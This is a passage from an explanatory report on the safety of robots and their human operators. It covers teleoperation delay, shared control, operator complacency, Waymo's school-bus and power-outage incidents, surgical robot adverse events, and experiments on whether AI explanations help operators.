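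Better maintenance can sometimes remove the conflict, as another of their examples shows. A robot's estimate of its own position must never be wrong by more than 0.50 metres. The error is normally below 0.10 metres and grows by up to 0.02 metres a day between services. If a service can take seven days to arrange, the error may grow by 0.14 metres between the alarm and the service, so the alarm has to sound when the error reaches 0.36 metres, or earlier. That threshold is well above the normal error, so false alarms should be rare.

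If the error grew by 0.08 metres a day, it could increase by 0.56 metres in a week, and no alarm would be early enough. If the company hired more technicians to shorten the wait to three days, an alarm at 0.26 metres would be early enough, and the company could keep the robot both safe and available.

### Liability and disclosure

Fear of liability can discourage a company from disclosing incidents, since every report may help someone who sues it. Yang and colleagues warn that unreported interventions by operators weaken the evidence for a whole deployment. They recommend protecting people who report, defining reportable events clearly and, where appropriate, using independent logs. They do not measure how often liability keeps companies from reporting, and the size of this effect is unclear.

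Companies could have a strong incentive to hide incidents. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $1 million in claims, and a hidden incident has a 20% chance of coming out anyway. Hiding it would cost $200,000 on average, so a company that cares only about money would hide it. An extra penalty for concealment would have to exceed $4 million to change that decision, or $1 million if the chance of discovery were 50%.

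Cruise's two federal penalties for its reporting totaled $2 million, but losing its permits probably cost it much more. Inspections and independent logs may therefore improve disclosure more than larger fines would.

### Are robust models easier to interpret?

Robustness and explainability may support each other, at least in image classifiers. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's output. They tend to show recognisable parts of the object when the network has been trained to resist adversarial changes, but often look unrelated to the picture when it has not.

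Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, found that the link between a model's robustness and how closely its saliency map resembles the picture is exact for linear models. Suppose a picture has two pixels, with values 3 and 4. A linear model multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and gives one answer if the total is positive and another if it is negative. Its saliency map is the two weights. If the weights are 3 and 4, matching the picture, the total is 25 and the smallest change to the picture that brings the total to zero has size 25 / 5 = 5. If the weights are 1 and 0, the total is 3 and a change of size 3 is enough, so this model is easier to fool. In neural networks, the link was stronger the more nearly linear the network was.

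*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports clearer maps from robust models trained in several ways, which suggests a general tendency. The maps may be clearer because adversarially trained networks rely more on an object's overall shape and less on its texture, a finding that *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (2022) cites from earlier research. But *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) found interpretable maps even in networks that were trained against only weak attacks and were not highly robust, so a clear map does not require high robustness.

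A map can look clear without being faithful to the model. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reported maps that looked better but made no quantitative claim about them. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) provides stronger evidence because it tested the maps of adversarially trained networks and found them quantitatively meaningful as well as visually clearer.

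Tocchetti and colleagues found few studies of whether the features that robust models use remain meaningful to people. These results also come from image classifiers, so they may not apply to a policy that controls a robot. A buyer who wanted clearer maps would also have to accept the loss of accuracy that adversarial training can cause.

### Which property do published frameworks put first?

Published frameworks disagree about which property comes first, partly because they have different purposes. In NIST's diagram, the base is validity and reliability, which includes robustness, and safety is one of the characteristics that rest on it. Accountability and transparency form a vertical box because they relate to every other characteristic.

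NIST calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness. The hospital cart is consistent with this, since a cart that rarely delivers anything may be safe, but no ward could rely on it. Putting validity and reliability first is a judgement about what trustworthiness means, not a finding from data about failures. NIST also accepts that measuring a trade-off doesn't settle how to resolve it, which depends on the values at stake.

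RAIN, a British research programme on robots for the nuclear industry, published the white paper *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* in 2021. It has separate principles for human-controlled and autonomous robots in hazardous places. For human-controlled robots, it recommends a work area with safety constraints, several parallel safety systems, the most thorough checks on the most critical parts, and evidence that operators are competent. Logging requires the informed consent of the people involved.

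In the white paper, the principle that decision-making software should be transparent appears only in the part on autonomous robots. This makes sense because a robot operated by a person makes fewer decisions of its own that need explaining. The principles are expert judgement, and the paper says that their numbering is not an order of importance.

Methnani's survey of variable autonomy focuses instead on transparency and explainability, partly because researchers in that field have neglected them. This neglect is a good reason to study them more, but it does not show that they matter more than safety.

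Two frameworks for AI-driven robots from July 2026 start with safety and performance. Yang and colleagues describe robust and safe operation as the technical foundation, and place explainability under accountability and oversight. They reason that a robot's failures have immediate physical effects, and cite research in which physical safety is the dominant governance concern about robots. That research is evidence of what people worry about, but it doesn't establish which property prevents the most harm.

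*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires both safety and task capability, which includes robustness, and doesn't allow either to make up for the other. It grades deployments from T0 to T5 on five dimensions, and a grade can't exceed the weakest safety-critical dimension. If each dimension had a score, a robot with four 5s and a 1 on a safety-critical dimension would average 4.2 but couldn't be graded above T1. NIST similarly considers trustworthiness only as strong as its weakest characteristics.

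This rule seems right for machines that can injure people, since good records don't make a collision less harmful. Explainability is not one of the five dimensions, so a robot could get a high grade without explaining its actions. The grades are proposed for analysis, not for certification, and they too rest mainly on judgement.

Putting safety first still leaves open which kind of safety. *From bits to atoms* (2026) distinguishes functional safety, which concerns failing components, physical safety, which concerns contact with people, and behavioural safety, which concerns bad decisions in unpredictable surroundings, and treats all three as current problems. A limit on force makes contact less dangerous, but the robot can still make a bad decision, such as stopping in front of a fire exit.

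## How do a robot and its operator fail together?

An operator could move a robot away from a fire exit, which is one reason for having an operator. But a person and a machine can cause accidents that neither would have caused alone. The operator may act on an outdated picture, steer against the machine, misjudge what it is doing or stop watching it.

### Delay between operator and robot

Suppose someone is driving a car remotely at 10 miles per hour, about 4.5 metres per second, when a child steps into the road. If the picture and the driver's command together take 200 milliseconds to travel, the car covers 0.9 metres during that delay. It covers another 4.5 metres if the driver takes a second to react, and about 2 metres more if the car then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The total is 7.4 metres, compared with 6.5 for a driver sitting in the car.

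Delay is harder to cope with when the operator has to make continuous corrections. Suppose a surgeon moves an instrument at 20 millimetres per second and stops when she sees it reach the target. With a total delay of 300 milliseconds, the instrument stops 6 millimetres past the target. If she moves it back at the same speed, she overshoots by 6 millimetres in the other direction. Operators often learn to move a little, wait for the picture to catch up and move again. This works on a stationary object but not in moving traffic.

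In *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?* (2019), Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues found that a delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make their 28 participants drive worse in a simulator. Xu, Perez and colleagues tested delays of up to a second on a surgical simulator in *Determination of the Latency Effects on Surgical Performance* (2014). They considered delays of up to 200 milliseconds ideal and 300 still suitable, but found surgery quite difficult at 800 or more. Surgeons may tolerate more delay than drivers because they can usually slow down. In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg with an average delay of about 155 milliseconds.

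*A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2025) covers 38 papers on remotely operated robots that move around and handle objects, and finds that their developers often ignored delays or did not measure them. It suggests letting the robot take over when the delay is long and returning control to the operator when it is short. That would reduce overshooting, but the operator would have to keep track of who was in control.

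### Mixed commands

Under shared control, the software may calculate a robot's sideways speed as a weighted average:

sideways speed = *w* × operator's command + (1 − *w*) × machine's command

Let *w* be the operator's share of control, from 0 to 1. Suppose a robot is moving forward at 0.5 metres per second towards a post 1 metre away. The operator steers left at 0.3 metres per second, and the machine steers right at the same speed. If *w* = 0.5, the sideways speed is 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0, and the robot drives straight into the post. Either command alone would have moved it 0.6 metres to one side in the two seconds before it reached the post.

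Giving the operator somewhat more weight may not help. If the robot needs to move 0.4 metres sideways to clear the post, a weight of 0.7 for the operator moves it only 0.24 metres. The robot follows the operator past the post on the left only if the operator's weight is at least 0.83, and follows the machine past it on the right only if that weight is at most 0.17. With any weight in between, the robot hits the post.

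An operator who doesn't know that the machine is steering the other way will probably push harder. With equal weights, doubling her command to 0.6 metres per second moves the robot 0.3 metres, which is still not enough. A better design would have the machine estimate which side she has chosen and plan its path on that side. A safety filter could also prevent the collision, though it might leave the robot stuck in front of the post.

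### Narrow views and unclear control

A camera with a 60-degree field of view shows a strip only 2.3 metres wide at a distance of 2 metres, so a person standing 1.5 metres to one side of the centre is outside the picture. A wider lens would include her but spread the same number of pixels over a larger scene. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide, a 20-centimetre warning lamp 40 metres away is between five and six pixels across with the 60-degree lens and fewer than two with a 120-degree lens. More cameras can solve this, but then the operator has to choose which one to watch.

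Operators can also be wrong about what the machine is controlling. In 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 approached San Francisco too slowly and struck a sea wall, and three passengers died. US investigators found that the pilot had unintentionally switched off the automatic speed control and that the crew had not monitored the speed adequately. The aircraft followed its settings, but the crew expected it to behave differently.

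The same confusion can affect robots whose level of autonomy changes during a task. *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy* distinguishes systems by whether only the person, only the machine, or both can change the level. If the machine can hand control back, the operator has to notice immediately. For example, if a robot arm holding up a heavy pipe hands control back while the operator is reaching for her coffee, nothing keeps the pipe in place.

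### Losing attention while supervising

In supervisory control, the operator may have almost nothing to do for hours. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation often leaves people with the work they are worst at. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tend to be the hardest. The operator needs more skill in an emergency but has had less practice. She also has to keep watching in the meantime, and Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens.

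That estimate came from experiments by Norman Mackworth in the 1940s. His participants watched a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and had to respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each half hour after that.

People are also bad at catching failures in automation that behaves consistently. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had participants perform two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants detected about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82% when it varied. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they caught most of the failures. This suggests that a person supervising one robot may do reasonably well but will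 miss much more if she also has other work.

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) examines what happens after automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an automated adviser, which then stopped working. Those who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide on their own. The effect was smaller for participants who had stayed partly involved.

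In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley concluded that the more reliable and robust automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to be able to take over. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous error every 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches 80% of these errors, so one gets past her every 5,000 hours. Engineers then make the robot five times as reliable, but the supervisor becomes less attentive and catches only 30%. An error now gets past her about every 7,100 hours, compared with every 25,000 hours if she still caught 80%.

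The automated test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had a supervising driver behind the wheel. US investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the impact. They concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

### The Austin school bus

Remote assistance avoids much of this problem because the operator only has to respond when the car requests help. But the car has to request help at the right time, the operator has to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly, and the car has to use the response appropriately.

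In Austin, Texas, a robotaxi operated by Waymo, an Alphabet company, sent a question at the right time and received the wrong answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended. The road had no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

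An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The robotaxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on the robotaxi's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and nobody was hurt.

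The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not explain why the agent answered "No". According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the agency opened its investigation in January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months. A final report may therefore not appear until early 2027. The NTSB can't force Waymo to change anything, but companies usually follow its recommendations.

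Senator Edward J. Markey investigated remote assistance in 2026. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* raises the possibility that the agent had no US driving licence or that a slow connection delivered outdated information. Neither explanation seems very likely. Waymo's agents without US licences work overseas, and this one was in Michigan. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US agents, which is far too short to make an active bus look inactive. The other cars passing the bus may have misled the agent, or the signals may have been hard to see on a screen. Confirming either explanation would require evidence from Waymo's records of what the agent saw.

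The car could have handled the answer better whatever the reason for it. Suppose its software was 90% sure that the signals were active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals were active is still:

(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 32%

A car that drove on would therefore have about a one-in-three chance of passing an active school bus, while waiting or asking a second agent would delay it only briefly. The real probabilities are unknown, but a single "No" should rarely be enough for the car to proceed when a mistake could kill a child.

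Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported that Waymo responded briefly to the NTSB's account, saying it appreciated the agency's work. When the investigation opened, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, had pointed out that none of the incidents involved a collision, and said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He added that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. Waymo's total was about two dozen at that point. Those figures can't show which is safer, because human drivers also encounter far more school buses.

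Waymo already had a software problem around school buses. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 vehicles because they could stop for a bus and then set off again too early. It said it had updated all of them by 17 November, nearly two months before the incident on East Oltorf Street. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses until it had fixed the problem, but the company refused.

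In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks failures of automated systems (*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). NHTSA intends to determine what caused the later incidents, but the inquiry is not a finding that the update failed. It may establish how many of those incidents involved a wrong answer from a remote agent.

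### What seven companies told a senator

In February 2026, Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven developers of self-driving vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. None would disclose how often its vehicles needed help.

All seven companies claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo, for example, said its driving system could reject an agent's suggestion when it considered that appropriate, but the system failed to do so in Austin. One case can't show how often this safeguard fails, but it does show that the safeguard can fail, so the quality of the agents' answers still matters.

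Most of the companies said their staff advise the vehicle but do not drive it. The exception was Tesla, whose remote staff can take control and drive at up to 10 miles per hour, which makes them teleoperators while they drive. In a letter quoted by Futurism, Tesla described this as a "final escalation maneuver" for rare cases when everything else has failed, and said it let the company move a badly placed vehicle promptly.

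The companies also gave different figures for delay. The table shows one-way delays in milliseconds, with a dash where the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey quotes no figure.

| Company | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US agents | 150 | – |
| Waymo, overseas agents | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional, vehicle to operator | 300 | – |
| Motional, operator to vehicle | 80 | – |
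| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora | Not provided | Not provided |
| Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

Markey's office treats the variation as a serious safety risk, which seems too strong for remote assistance. When an agent has to tell a stationary car whether a lane is open, an extra 100 milliseconds matters much less than the seconds the agent needs to examine the picture. The office acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for this kind of help, and the driving simulator study it cites, by Neumeier and colleagues, was about direct remote driving. Delay therefore matters most for Tesla, which provided no figures.

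About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and the company requires them to hold a local driving licence instead of a US one. Markey reasonably objects that traffic rules differ between countries. This matters particularly for school buses, because many countries have no similar rule about stopping for them. But the Austin agent made an error while working in Michigan, so employing agents in the US doesn't prevent errors.

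Tesla said that disclosing how often its staff take over would reveal trade secrets. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to NHTSA, thinks the company withholds the figures because they would show how limited the vehicles are. The public needs these figures to judge how much of the driving depends on people. However, as with incident counts, the number of requests for help alone could make a cautious company look worse than a careless one. Publishing that number together with the share of requests that agents answered wrongly and the share of wrong answers that the vehicles rejected would be more useful.

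### The San Francisco power failure

Waymo told Senator Markey that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars, which can be enough on an ordinary day if the cars need help at different times. If each car needed a minute of help every two hours, about 25 agents would be busy on average.

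On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that the requests backed up, and some cars waited in the street for an answer.

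A fleet of robotaxis can need checks faster than its remote agents can complete them. Waymo operated about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Suppose each car needed a one-minute check after every ten minutes of driving, and all 70 agents worked on San Francisco alone. The agents could complete 70 checks a minute, but 1,000 moving cars would need 100. The queue would grow until only 700 cars were moving. Of the 300 stopped cars, 70 would be with an agent and 230 would be waiting. Each car would wait more than three minutes before an agent began to look at its junction.

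Stationary cars can then create more requests by blocking other cars. In pictures of the outage, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Agents who treat each car as a separate problem may tell one to move when another is in its way. To clear the jam, somebody has to work out the order in which the cars should move.

Waymo confirmed at a city hearing in March 2026 that the outage had overwhelmed its system. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reported that cars also stopped because the mobile network failed and they lost contact with the company. From the street, a car that can't reach an agent looks the same as one waiting in a queue for an agent. Waymo hasn't said how many cars each problem stopped, so it isn't clear how much adding staff would have helped.

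News outlets also disagree on the number of stranded cars. CBS News gives 63 reported cases of cars stopped in junctions, while Local News Matters says that more than 1,500 robotaxis became inoperable, which is more than Axios' estimate of the whole local fleet. The two outlets may be counting different things, since a car that has pulled over and parked is inoperable but doesn't block traffic.

Some of the stopped cars obstructed emergency services. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reported that at 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a robotaxi was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's first-responder line 31 times, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San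 Francisco over past failures*. Waymo later told a state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software fault in the cars. That fairly describes the staffing and the telephone line, but the cars' software also contributed by sending requests without accounting for how many other cars were waiting. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, blames regulation instead. He says the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but the rules required one.

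Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer checks. This should prevent the same backlog, though it also removes a human check that the company had introduced out of caution. Waymo hasn't said how often agents told a car not to go, a figure that would show how much protection the checks provided. The change wouldn't help much in an earthquake, when thousands of cars could meet blocked roads at once. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Cummings calls for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

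Sometimes a remote agent cannot solve the problem in time. In early 2026, a Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer got in and drove the robotaxi out of the way. A robot that works in public therefore needs controls that a stranger can use in an emergency.

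### Surgical robots

Surgery has a much longer record of human-operated robots, although it is hard to interpret. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had received about surgical robots between 2000 and 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. In about 15% of the reports, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument had fallen into the patient. In about 9%, an instrument had moved or operated when it shouldn't have. Reported deaths and injuries stayed fairly steady from 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 procedures.

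Some of the 144 deaths may have resulted from complications that would also have occurred in an ordinary operation. A short report may not contain enough detail to distinguish a surgeon's mistake from a mechanical fault, and some accidents involve both. Many events also go unreported, so the real rate could be higher. The study covers surgical robots up to 2013, and hospitals now use newer models.

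Later records suggest that electrical power is still a problem. *Citizen Petition* (2026) asks the FDA to seek a recall of the da Vinci 5, a surgical robot made by Intuitive Surgical. The petitioners argue that a loss of power can leave the surgeon without a picture or control while the instruments are still inside the patient. In December 2024, Intuitive warned customers that power fluctuations could interrupt the system and damage its circuit boards, and recommended precautions such as an external backup power supply.

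The petition also shows how much a count depends on the search. A keyword search of the FDA's database for power problems in da Vinci robots returned 2,435 reports. Of these, 928 had arrived since the start of 2025, and only 50 carried the da Vinci 5's clearance number. The petitioners read them and judged that at least 17, and perhaps 35, concerned the problem they were describing. They may have missed others, because some reports carry the wrong clearance number or none.

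The petition doesn't include the number of operations surgeons performed with this model. Intuitive placed 362 of the robots in hospitals in 2024 and 870 in 2025, so the number of reports would probably have risen even if each robot had stayed equally reliable. The petition was also written by people who want a recall. Some of its examples began with a power cut in the hospital, so the building failed as well as the robot, but power cuts are predictable and a surgical robot should cope with them.

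A recall in November 2025 involved a different kind of operator, the service technician. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026), Intuitive had introduced a test to find bent screws in the robots' arms, because a bent screw could eventually break. The software ran the test but did not tell technicians whether an arm had passed, so they could not act on the result, and arms that failed the test stayed in use. The recall covered 219 units, and Intuitive told hospitals to stop using the affected systems until it had corrected them.

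### Harms that operators prevented

Accident records are biased against operators, because a surgeon who stops a robot in time may have nothing to report. Surgical records still contain some evidence of rescues. In several reports quoted by the *Citizen Petition*, the robot lost power or would not restart, and the team finished the operation by ordinary keyhole surgery or with another robot. Surgical teams also had to work around most of the system errors in the older FDA reports. Some of those patients would probably have come to harm without someone there to take over, but the reports can't show how many.

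Remote helpers can also reduce harm after a crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road from behind a parked car. She had minor injuries. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), reports that the car stopped almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Koopman had called for this kind of human involvement after the Cruise crash. Nobody can tell, however, whether the Waymo car would have moved safely without the agent's help.

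To find out how much harm remote helpers prevent, a company could replay past requests in a simulator and check what the car would have done without an answer. It would also have to count the harm the helpers cause. Suppose helpers answer 50 of 1,000 requests wrongly and the car always follows their answers. If the car alone would have chosen wrongly in 200 of the 1,000 cases, the helpers prevent 150 errors overall. But if the car often asks for help it doesn't need, and would have been wrong only 20 times, the helpers add 30 errors. Outsiders can't make this comparison because none of the seven companies gave Markey's office even the number of requests.

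## Does explaining the machine help its operator?

A remote helper who has to tell a robotaxi whether a school bus is loading children might answer better if the car also showed what it had detected and its confidence in each detection. But she might just accept the car's assessment more often, including when it is wrong.

A useful explanation has to help an operator accept the machine's good actions, reject its bad ones and take over in time, without adding much work. Over-reliance means following the machine when it is wrong, and under-reliance means overruling it when it is right. An operator's trust is calibrated if it matches how reliable the machine is in the current situation. For example, she might trust a delivery robot to follow a pavement but check its decisions at every crossing.

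A rise in overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. Suppose a robot asks an operator to approve 1,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. Without explanations, she approves 90% of the safe actions and rejects half of the dangerous ones, so she makes 810 + 50 = 860 correct decisions. With explanations, she approves 96% of the safe actions but rejects only 35% of the dangerous ones, which gives 864 + 35 = 899. Her accuracy rises from 86% to about 90%, but she approves 65 dangerous actions instead of 50.

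### Experiments with AI advice

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in these experiments the AI alone did better than people using its help. In one, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. The explanations may have improved decisions only by persuading people to agree with an AI that was more accurate than they were.

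Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people and an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that influenced the AI most. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. That difference could easily be due to chance.

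On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help. In a sample of written comments, 42% of participants mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% had used them to check the AI's reasoning. The participants were online workers doing short tasks, so trained operators might behave differently.

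A larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference.

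Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people classified about 81% of bird pictures correctly, the AI about 73%, and the two together about 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. These results are encouraging for robots that ask for help with scenes people understand better than the software does.

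These averages combine very different experiments, so explanations could still help under particular conditions. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiments and identified one possible condition, that participants are told the right answer after each decision. When participants got explanations but no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When they got both, the combination tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), though the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero.

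That result is based on only 24 comparisons. No experiment in the collection gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways. Still, it is plausible that people need to see when an explanation accompanied a wrong answer before they can learn how much weight to give explanations. The typical experiment gave participants little chance to learn this, with one session, no practice and about 30 decisions.

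Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* that explanations helped factory workers and radiologists in experiments. They had expected explanations to help people check an AI's prediction against their own knowledge of the field, and professionals have more of that knowledge than online workers. But Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, so expertise may not fully explain the benefit.

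Incorrect explanations can do harm even when the advice is correct. In an experiment with 160 people, *Don't be Fooled* (2024) found that such explanations reduced the team's performance and led people to infer faulty methods, which hurt their performance after the AI's help ended. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) found that imperfect explanations affected reliance and team performance among 136 participants. An operator who learns from a robot's explanations therefore needs them to be faithful, since she may later have to work without the robot's help.

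### Experiments on supervising robots

Research on robot operators mostly uses "transparency" to mean displays that show what a machine is doing and why. A common guide is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which divides this information into three levels. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) explains the model and reviews experiments based on it. The last column applies the model to a delivery robot.

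| Level | Information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's current state, goals and plans | "Turning into Mill Lane" |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | "Roadworks on the usual route" |
| 3 | Its predictions and how uncertain they are | "Probably four minutes late" |

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) describes an experiment in which participants commanded several uncrewed vehicles of different types. For each mission, a software agent recommended a best plan and a second choice. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

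Performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not. An operator who always took the agent's first choice would have been wrong in nine of the 24 missions. The experiment also suggests that an explanation can help when the operator knows something the agent does not. For example, if she sees that the agent chose a plan to save fuel, and she knows that the commander cares only about speed, she can tell that the plan is wrong.

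Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency*, also reported that performance improved and trust became better calibrated as transparency increased. Their work comes from the same line of research, so it is not fully independent support.

Another experiment in the 2018 review used a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched for threats while tracking the robot on a display with simple icons. They tried four versions of the display. One showed only the robot's current state, another added its main reason for acting, a third also included its predictions, and the fourth also included its uncertainty.

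People understood the robot's reasoning better when the display included predictions than when it gave reasons without predictions. They also predicted the robot's behaviour better, and their workload did not increase. Their knowledge of its current state was about the same with every version, and adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. The effects were modest, and the choice of display accounted for about 6% of the variation in how well people understood the robot. Trust was also highest when the display included predictions, but higher trust is an improvement only if the robot is trustworthy.

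The review cites a 2014 experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which people identified targets with an automated classifier. Information about the sensors' accuracy and the system's uncertainty improved their performance but also slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

Too much information may bring back over-reliance. Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy of robotic vehicles with help from RoboLeader, a program that suggested route changes. Some participants received only the suggestion, some also received a reason, and others received more detail about the reasoning. The reason reduced the tendency to accept bad suggestions, but the extra detail increased it again.

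The basis of a person's trust may matter as much as its strength. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. People relied on the swarm more when their trust came mainly from its reliability, and rejected more of its errors when their trust came from its transparency. The second effect is more useful to an operator whose job is to catch errors.

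van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments in safety-critical work and found a generally positive effect. Transparency tended to improve performance and awareness of the situation without adding workload when operators responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. The review does not extend this conclusion to people who only monitor a machine. About half of the experiments had a military setting, often with drones, and only one fell under robotics.

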